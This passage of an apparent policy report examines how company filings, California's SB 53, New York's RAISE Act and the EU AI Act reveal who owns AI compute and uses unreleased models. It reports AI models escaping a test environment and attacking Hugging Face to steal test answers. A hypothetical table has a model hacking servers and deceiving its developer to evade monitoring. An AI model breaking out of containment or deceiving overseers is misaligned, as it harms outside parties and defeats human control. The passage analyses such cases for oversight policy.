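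The two assumptions must also be consistent. If the price of an "installed" chip already includes part of the building and its cooling, counting only 50 to 70% of the spending subtracts those costs twice and makes the chip count too low. Amazon's capital spending also includes delivery warehouses, and any company may pay for equipment months before switching it on.

This method can go badly wrong when a company rents most of its hardware, as Anthropic does. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Under the same assumptions, that would buy 5,000 to 11,000 chips. But by 30 June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

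A better estimate for a tenant starts from its running costs. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, or about $4.5 million for each of the quarter's 2,208 hours. If a rented chip cost $2 to $4 an hour, again an illustrative price, the bill would have covered 1.1 to 2.2 million chips running continuously. The true number could be lower because the bill includes other infrastructure.

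No single rental price is right for the whole bill either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to capacity Anthropic rented at short notice, which cost more than its long-term contracts. Paying more for the same compute would make Anthropic look larger in this estimate.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares nearly $10 billion in that quarter with $433 million in all of 2023. The number of chips could have grown faster or slower than spending, depending on how prices changed. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which could move some costs from rent to capital spending without changing how much compute it uses.

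The contracts that Anthropic attached to its registration statement could have settled some of these questions, but the company blacked out the price of each chip pod and the capacity units that determine Amazon's financing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). SEC rules allow companies to redact information that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. The pod price would replace one of the widest assumptions in the estimate with an actual figure.

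### Why some chips appear twice and others never

Accounts follow legal ownership, and financing can separate the owner of a chip from its user. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash for the rent. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes reports of a more complicated $36 billion deal, in which a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold particular assets and debts) would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed. If it did, the legal owner of those chips would be a little-known company that might file nothing with the SEC.

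Researchers who add up companies' filings can count the same chips several times. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its chips from other companies and also sells capacity to Anthropic. Suppose a small cloud company buys 100,000 chips and rents them to Microsoft, which rents them to an AI developer. The cloud company reports capital spending, while Microsoft and the developer each report a commitment. A researcher who converted all three figures into chip counts and added them would get 300,000. To avoid this, researchers have to count each chip once, under the company that bought it, and keep a separate tally of who uses it.

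Materiality creates a less obvious gap because it depends on the size of the company. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's 10 November prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC in 2026, and counted 18 relationships. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases, only Anthropic did in eight, only the other company did in four, and neither did in two.

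Every supplier whose contract with Anthropic was worth at least 39% of its revenue each year named Anthropic in at least one filing. Google's $121.3 billion contract is worth about 4% of its parent Alphabet's revenue each year, and Alphabet referred to Anthropic only as "a private company". Microsoft's filings did not name Anthropic either. Amazon did name it, although the contract was worth just 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, so the pattern is not a firm rule. The pattern still points to a serious weakness for tracking concentrated power, because bigger companies can leave larger deals undescribed. Akamai, a much smaller company, announced an $11.6 billion agreement that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention.

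A company can also stop naming a customer after the first announcement. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus, then called it "Customer B" in its next quarterly report. A researcher who started with the quarterly reports would have to work out who Customer B was.

Two companies may report different values for the same asset. Amazon valued its convertible notes in Anthropic at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the companies use different methods, but Cape Fear Advisors could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion.

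Private companies are the largest omission. Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012. Before the Act, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The Act raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy "accredited" investors. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count, and a special-purpose vehicle that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025. Anthropic has since listed, and SpaceX listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both chose to list, but a developer that can raise enough money privately may never have to. New York's ownership statement for large developers could cover part of this gap.

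### Records of power use and exports

Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on chip prices. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a site with 100 megawatts of computing load could run roughly 77,000 of them. The same site could run a different number of newer chips, and its power use alone would not show whether it was running AI or storing email.

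The European Union collects this kind of data for individual sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing load, enough for fewer than 400 H100s, so any frontier cluster in the EU would far exceed the threshold. The directive requires information including the owner's and operator's names, the municipality, the installed power and the yearly energy use. Outsiders with all of this information could map much of Europe's computing capacity.

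Data centre operators report every year to a European database, but the detailed rules keep the figures for individual sites confidential, and the European Commission publishes totals for countries and for the EU as a whole. Operators must also publish some information themselves, except for business secrets. The directive that requires this reporting exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. Knowing who operates a site also may not identify who owns the chips, because the operator of a shared building may own none of them.

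The US Energy Information Administration publishes data on individual power plants but has no comparable regular survey of data centres. In January 2024 it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centres, to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued the following month, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. The agency normally publishes the results of its energy-use surveys as totals, so even a national survey might not show who owns the data centres.

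Export-licence applications contain better information about ownership. An exporter must tell BIS who is buying the goods, who will end up using them, how many there are and what they are worth. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps this information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees with jurisdiction can still request it.

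Licence records also leave out the most important owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A US company does not need an export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas. Complete licence records could therefore cover at most the other 28%, and in practice less, because exports to many allied countries need no licence either. An approved licence shows only what a buyer was allowed to receive, which may be more than it bought. Smuggled chips do not appear in licence records.

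### How Epoch AI combines the evidence

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by starting with the companies that design the chips. A tenant's contract can appear in several companies' accounts, but the designer sells each chip only once, so sales give a more reliable world total than adding up buyers' commitments. Researchers can divide that total among owners using capital spending and other public information. For individual sites, Epoch AI also uses satellite images and construction permits, which can show whether a building exists and how much cooling equipment it has.

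The total is growing quickly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is consistent with Emberson's higher figure of 3.3, because Emberson measures all the chips available and includes the surge in sales in 2023. The choice of figure affects estimates of a company's share. If a company doubled its chips in a year, its share would fall by 20% if the world total grew 2.5 times, and by 39% if it grew 3.3 times.

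The estimates are less certain for chips used than for chips sold. For example, only Google knows how it divides its chips, so better data on sales or buildings would not narrow Epoch AI's wide range for Google DeepMind.

H100-equivalents can also be misleading. Bogaart and colleagues point out that newer chips can improve much more at running trained models than their peak speeds suggest. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore serve very different numbers of customers.

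### What the accounts show about market power

Anthropic's registration statement is strong evidence that the company depends on a few much larger ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own part of the company, sell its models to their cloud customers and offer competing models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic through the compute it supplies or the sales it handles.

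Financing also gives suppliers influence over Anthropic. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, but some of the money depends on revenue targets and on conditions in Anthropic's agreements with other compute suppliers. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing capacity targets. These terms could reward Anthropic for expanding with its existing suppliers and make it harder to leave them.

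There is also evidence that the suppliers do not control Anthropic. Their Class N shares give them almost no votes, and Anthropic spreads its work over four families of chips from several suppliers. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the contracted future revenue that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September.

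Whether Anthropic or its suppliers have more power probably depends on what happens when chips are scarce. Anthropic's lack of other options matters a great deal if Amazon or Google can put its own models first during a shortage. Contracts that guarantee delivery on fixed dates would give the suppliers less room to do this. The minimum spending figures don't settle the question, and the redacted capacity terms make it harder for outsiders to check.

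The accounts are weaker evidence about the market as a whole. They don't show what share of the world's compute Anthropic uses, how much of that share goes to training, or whether the company keeps its best models for its own staff. A competition regulator could demand the full contracts and internal records from all the companies involved, but researchers have to wait for the next quarterly reports, in which the biggest suppliers may still not name their customers.

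## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. These reports come closer to showing whether a developer keeps its best models for its own staff, which company accounts do not reveal. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats most of SB 53's text and also requires each large developer to state who owns it. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three are safety laws, so any information they produce about power is mostly a by-product.

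### Which developers SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. These "frontier developers" must publish a short report when they release a model, and they must report serious incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer and must also publish a safety framework and file summaries about internal use.

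The count of operations includes later training. A model initially trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but fine-tuning it with another 3 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

The revenue test misses well-funded developers that sell little. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors and spends three years building a model for its own use without selling anything. It has too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer, so it doesn't have to file anything about internal use. It also never has to publish a report, because it never releases the model. Its only reporting duty is to tell the state about any critical safety incident.

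Owning hardware does not bring a company under SB 53, so the law would not apply to Oracle, one of the largest owners of AI compute, unless Oracle trained a frontier model itself.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell who is covered, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computation they used to train a model. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a company or model meets the definitions.

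### What developers have to publish

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators and responding to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Three of the ten subjects concern models that outsiders can't use. The framework must explain how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

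SB 53 does not define "extensively", which leaves developers to choose how to measure use. Suppose 40 of a company's 5,000 employees use a new model to automate AI research, and their work takes up half of the company's compute. The company could say that its use is not extensive because fewer than 1% of employees use the model, even though it is one of the company's most heavily used models by compute.

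Even a detailed framework describes a company's procedures rather than its models, so a reader could learn exactly how the company reviews its internal models without learning how many it has.

The transparency report that the statute requires at release contains basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model. The report does not have to include the number of users, the training compute or the date when staff began using the model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information from anything they publish under the law, but they must describe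 what kind of information they removed and why.

A developer must publish this report when it makes a model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that released its best model to only five corporate customers would therefore still have to publish a report. The section on restrictions might show that access was limited, but the developer would not have to name the customers.

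### What the state learns about internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". This is the closest the law comes to filling the gap on internal deployment, but developers do not have to list their internal models or report how many employees use them or how much compute they take up. A developer that assessed three unreleased models together and found no catastrophic risk could probably comply with a short statement saying so.

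The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company would not create that kind of risk just because its executives kept a powerful model to themselves.

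The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. The summaries could therefore omit some of the uses that matter most to anyone tracking state power.

Summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing, and Cal OES does not have to agree to that schedule. If one developer filed quarterly and another once a year, even Cal OES would find it hard to compare the two developers at a given date.

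An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes that the bill's supporters had accepted to address opponents' concerns. One replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for Cal OES. Others dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

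CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill's official summary, shows that incident reports would originally have gone to the Attorney General. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. At least one change went against the industry, however. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final version halved that figure.

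Some secrecy is reasonable. The Legislature found that disclosing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and an assessment might well describe a weakness that an attacker could use. But these risks better justify redacting passages than withholding every summary. SB 53 already lets developers redact the frameworks and release reports they publish, and it could have treated internal-use assessments the same way.

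Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries. The statute allows the office to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but has no similar provision for the summaries.

Cal OES has opened an online portal for critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It does not seem to have published how many filings it has received, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have filed summaries. From 1 January 2027, it must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. The report need only cover critical safety incidents, so the number of internal-use summaries could remain unknown. The statute does not expressly require Cal OES to publish the report, though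 reports to the Legislature usually become public.

### One model from training to release

The table follows an invented model, Heron, through a year at Alder, a large frontier developer that files its internal-use summaries every quarter.

| Month | What happens | What Alder has to file |
|---|---|---|
| January | Alder starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| April | Training ends and 40 researchers start using Heron | Nothing |
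| June | Alder assesses the catastrophic risk from its internal use of Heron | A confidential summary to Cal OES with its next quarterly filing |
| August | Heron breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt and the damage is small | Probably nothing |
| September | Heron deceives Alder to get around its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | A confidential incident report to Cal OES within 15 days |
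| October | Outside specialists test Heron | Nothing |
| December | Alder starts selling access to Heron | A public transparency report |

Alder's staff use Heron for about eight months before any public filing has to mention it. If Alder never released the model, no public filing would ever have to mention it. By contrast, the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have required Alder to notify the agency of the training run, possibly before it began.

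The September report would give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The last item could alert Cal OES to an unreleased model that Alder had not yet assessed. Cal OES would include the incident in its yearly report but leave out Alder's name.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours. The developer must then notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, so the report may not go to Cal OES.

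### The breakouts that did not count as incidents

The August row resembles a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents joined the attack, which was essentially an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

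At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days and that none of them triggered the law.

This result is unsurprising given how the statute defines a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once that risk has materialised. Deception by a model can count without any harm, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

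Besides its importance for safety, the case matters for tracking internal deployment because it revealed that OpenAI was running a more capable model than any it had released. The public learned this from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, not from a mandatory filing. OpenAI may have sent Cal OES a summary of the risks of using that model internally, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

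Cal OES's first yearly report could therefore be nearly empty. The Governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If none of them met the definition, the report might record no incidents.

### New York's ownership statement

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses SB 53's definitions of frontier model, large developer and critical safety incident. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Filings go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay the office's costs.

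| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Every three months or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Sharing those summaries with other agencies | The statute does not mention it | The office may share them |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
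| Ownership statement | None | Every two years and after certain changes |
| Yearly report | From 2027, on incidents | From 2028, on incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |
| Wider reporting by rule | No general power | The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements |

The Hugging Face attack would not have been reportable even under New York's shorter deadline, because New York defines an incident the same way California does. Both states can let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's reporting rule. New York requires developers who do this to send its office copies of their federal incident reports, while California could accept a federal rule under which it receives no reports.

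The ownership statement is the more important addition. A large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. A beneficial owner is the person or entity that actually holds the interest, whatever name is on the share register. The statement must also list anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years, so filings in early 2027 will cover ownership since early 2022.

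For publicly traded companies, the threshold for listing an owner is 50%. Google DeepMind's statement would presumably name only its parent, Alphabet. The legislature may have assumed that securities filings already identify the main owners of listed companies, but Forms 13D and 13G don't cover Amazon's and Google's nonvoting stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares about six weeks before the act takes effect, so its first statement will follow the 50% rule and won't have to list Amazon or Google, whose stakes are capped far below that level. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had to list either company with a stake of at least 5%.

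The statement will therefore add the most information about developers that stay private, since many of them file nothing with the SEC about their owners. But the statute requires only the owners' names, not the size of their stakes. An investor that increased its holding from 6% to 45% could be listed the same way before and after. The office could ask for percentages, because it decides the form of the statement and can require further information.

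A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The act does not define a material change. If a developer decided that the investor's increase from 6% to 45% was not material because the list of names was the same, it might not report the increase until its next renewal, up to two years later.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, which would at least show outsiders which companies admit to being large frontier developers. It is less clear whether the office will publish the owners' names. The act specifically excludes contact details from publication, which suggests that the office may publish other parts of the statement. Its public-records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but does not mention ownership statements. The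 office could settle the question by committing to publish the names.

### Why a list of owners can miss who is in control

Shares do not always carry equal votes. Suppose a private developer has 100 million shares and its founder holds 4 million of them. Each of the founder's shares has 30 votes and every other share has one. The founder's votes are:

4 million × 30 = 120 million

The other 96 million shares have 96 million votes, so the founder has 120 million out of 216 million, or about 56%. The founder could win every ordinary shareholder vote, but a list of people who own at least 5% of the shares would leave the founder out.

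Whether New York's list would do so depends on what it means to own an "interest" in a developer, which the act does not define. SEC rules treat the power to vote shares as a form of beneficial ownership. If the office measured voting power as well as shares, the founder would appear. The same choice matters for listed companies such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes but owns far less than half the shares.

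The right to appoint directors can matter more than either, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An investor with a 3% stake might also negotiate a board seat or a veto over the sale of the company. A list based on 5% stakes would not show these rights.

Creditors can influence a developer without owning shares. A lender might forbid a developer to borrow from anyone else, or seize its chips after a missed payment. Broadcom agreed to accept notes from Anthropic in place of rent, which could give Broadcom a large interest in what Anthropic does. New York's statement does not cover debts or the cloud contracts that give a supplier power over a developer's compute.

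New York has partly dealt with one way of avoiding the threshold. Five investment funds could each hold 4% of a developer and vote their combined 20% together. The act defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so the office could require the developer to list the funds if someone knew about their agreement.

The office might collect more of this information through its rulemaking power. It can consider further reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. A rule requiring developers to disclose voting rights and the power to appoint directors would modestly extend the ownership statement. A rule requiring them to report how many internal models they have, or how many people use them, would fit with the existing duty to assess the risks of internal use. Developers could more easily challenge a rule on total chip ownership,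 because the act does not mention hardware.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10^26 threshold and also requires published frameworks and incident reports. The main difference is that it requires independent audits, which California's legislature dropped from SB 53. An audit could make a developer's disclosures more reliable, but it would give researchers new information about ownership or compute only if the auditor had to check and publish it.

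Other states could adopt this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the three laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports signs of a consensus around safety frameworks published by developers. If more states used the same definitions, more agencies would have access to filings, but the laws would have the same gaps. For example, an incident too minor to report in California would not have to be reported in those states either.

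### Paperwork or a source of evidence

Critics worry that developers will treat these laws as a box-ticking exercise. SB 53 sets no standard that a framework must meet, and since a developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes, it has a reason to keep its commitments vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

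An early dispute partly supports both the law's critics and its defenders. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only for models that can work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that this model could not. It based that conclusion on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and it has said that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The watchdog could make its accusation because the framework and the system card were public. But outsiders could not settle the dispute, because the answer depended on the framework's wording and on OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

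The most detailed defence of SB 53's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its title phrase comes from the California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues that shaped the law. Singer and colleagues argue that governments could entrench bad rules by acting too early, but could leave the public exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and allows public bodies to check their claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

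Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Readers should know about these moves, though they do not make the argument wrong. The report also acknowledges what is missing, including better ways to evaluate models and enough information on serious incidents.

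John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for letting developers choose their own safety tests, since a test written into law in 2025 could be useless by 2027. It is a much weaker argument against fixed questions about power. Questions about how many unreleased frontier models a company has, how many employees can use them and who appoints its directors would not go out of date when a new model appeared.

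So far, the critics have the stronger case on verification. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer, and most of the evidence about internal use goes to an office that must keep it confidential. The defenders are right that public frameworks give outsiders something to hold developers to, as the OpenAI dispute showed. Their larger claim, that the filings will help lawmakers write better laws, is hard to test before Cal OES produces its first yearly report.

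Pressure to strengthen SB 53 has grown since the summer. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, said in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) that Newsom should have signed his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, which once fought SB 53, asked California in August to toughen it. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026).

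*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations California published on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight throughout training and deployment, and transparency about the use of AI to develop new AI. The last could produce the most useful data on internal deployment, because developers may use their strongest unreleased models to build new ones. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether developers have to report this use and whether the public can read the reports.

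## What the EU AI Act makes model developers document

Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, under which they tell regulators how they use a new model to develop other models. California may soon require this too. The AI Act itself requires developers to record how much compute and energy they used to train each model, which company accounts don't reveal. Almost all of this information stays in the developers' own files or with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

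The Act covers much smaller models than the American state laws. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm, and its developer has extra duties. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

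| Duty | Models | Who gets the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Systemic-risk | The Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it |
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | All, except some open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information for firms that build on the model (Article 53, Annex XII) | All, except some open-source models | Those firms | Without a request |
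| Training-data summary (Article 53) | All | The public | When the model goes on the EU market |
| Risk assessment and incident reports (Article 55) | Systemic-risk | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | For serious incidents, "without undue delay" |

The open-source exception does not apply to systemic-risk models, so a developer can't avoid documenting a frontier model by giving it away.

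### Notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model

Notification is the EU's closest equivalent to the reports on training runs that BIS proposed in 2024. The two-week limit in the European Commission's *Article 52* can start before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP, because it also runs from the moment when "it becomes known" that the model will do so. This matters because large clusters pass the threshold quickly. A cluster just big enough to need reporting under the BIS proposal would take about three days:

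10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

A developer planning a run many times longer than that knows the outcome in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before training begins.

The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, but the developer doesn't have to state the final amount of training compute. The notices for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 10^27 could look similar. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. It can also designate smaller models that it considers risky enough.

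The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The list could be one of the Act's most useful results for outsiders because it would identify the largest models in one place. But the Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. A developer could argue that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret. If that argument succeeded, the list would omit the models that outsiders know least about.

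### What goes into the documentation form

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what technical documentation must contain, including training compute, energy use, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the methods of distribution. For systemic-risk models, it adds evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. The code of practice turns the general items into a standard form. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, mark which recipients each entry is for. These are the entries that matter most for tracking:

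| Entry | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request through the AI Office | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
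| Compute to run the model | FLOP for one benchmark task | The same | Nothing |
| Parameters | Number, to two significant figures | A range, the highest being over 1 trillion | The same range |
| Release channels | Every channel in the EU and the level of access it gives | The same | The channels open to them |
| Release dates | First release and EU release | The same | The same |

None of these entries goes to the public. Signatories need only "consider" publishing some of the information.

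The training-time entry could reveal the most about compute, because the AI Office can combine its two parts. Suppose the invented developer Alder trains a model for 80 days and uses 8 million H100-days, where one H100-day is one H100 chip running for a day. The average number of chips in use was:

8,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100,000 chips

The form requires only one significant figure for each number, so the true average could be between about 88,000 and 113,000. That is still much more precise than an estimate based on capital spending.

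The AI Office can also compare the entries with one another. At 40% utilisation, 8 million H100-days would produce about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If Alder had entered 1.0 × 10^26, its chips would have run at only 14% of their peak speed, which would be worth questioning. But all the figures come from Alder, so the AI Office could catch a careless error this way more easily than false figures chosen to agree with one another.

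National authorities get less detail on compute than the AI Office but the same detail on energy. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, Alder's training run would use about 250,000 megawatt-hours. An authority that knew Alder had used H100s could calculate from that figure that the run took about 8 million H100-days. But a developer can enter "N/A" for energy if its hardware or cloud supplier hasn't provided the information needed for an estimate. This exception could apply to developers that rely on rented compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

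Under *Annex XII* of the EU AI Act, firms that build products on a model get information to help them use it. This includes the number of parameters, which the Code of Practice's documentation form gives only as a range, but not training compute or energy use. Developers that signed the code must normally answer a firm's request for further necessary information within 14 days. These firms could distinguish a small model from a very large one, but they couldn't work out how much computing power its developer has.

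The Act requires developers to publish only one of these documents, the summary of training data. The summary might show whether a company trains on data from its own users, an advantage that a competitor without those users can't easily copy. It contains little information about who owns compute or who can use a model.

### Why a request produces a file and not a time series

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep the documentation up to date but to provide it only "upon request". Under the code, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the entries strictly necessary for the regulator's work at the time. Signatories keep old versions for ten years after a model goes on the market, so the AI Office could reconstruct a model's history, but only if it asked for them.

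The forms describe individual models, so even a complete set wouldn't show how a company changes over time. Suppose a company releases one model in January 2027 and another in March 2028, and triples its number of chips in between to serve more customers. The forms would record the two training runs but not the growth in chips. The entry for running a model covers a single benchmark task, so a company that performed the task a thousand times a day would enter the same figure as one that performed it a billion times a day.

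Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. If the AI Office requested Alder's form in February and Birch's in November, the figures would be from different dates and might cover different entries. The two companies might also count FLOP differently. The Commission can set common measurement methods through a further legal act, but without one, the form allows developers to describe their own methods.

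The AI Office could try to create a time series by sending every large developer the same request each quarter. It could justify this on the grounds that the Act includes "monitoring" general-purpose models in its role, and it's hard to monitor an industry without regular figures. But developers could object that a routine statistical survey isn't strictly necessary to check whether a particular model complies. It would be legally safer for the Commission to change the code to require a fixed annual return.

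### What reaches the AI Office without a request

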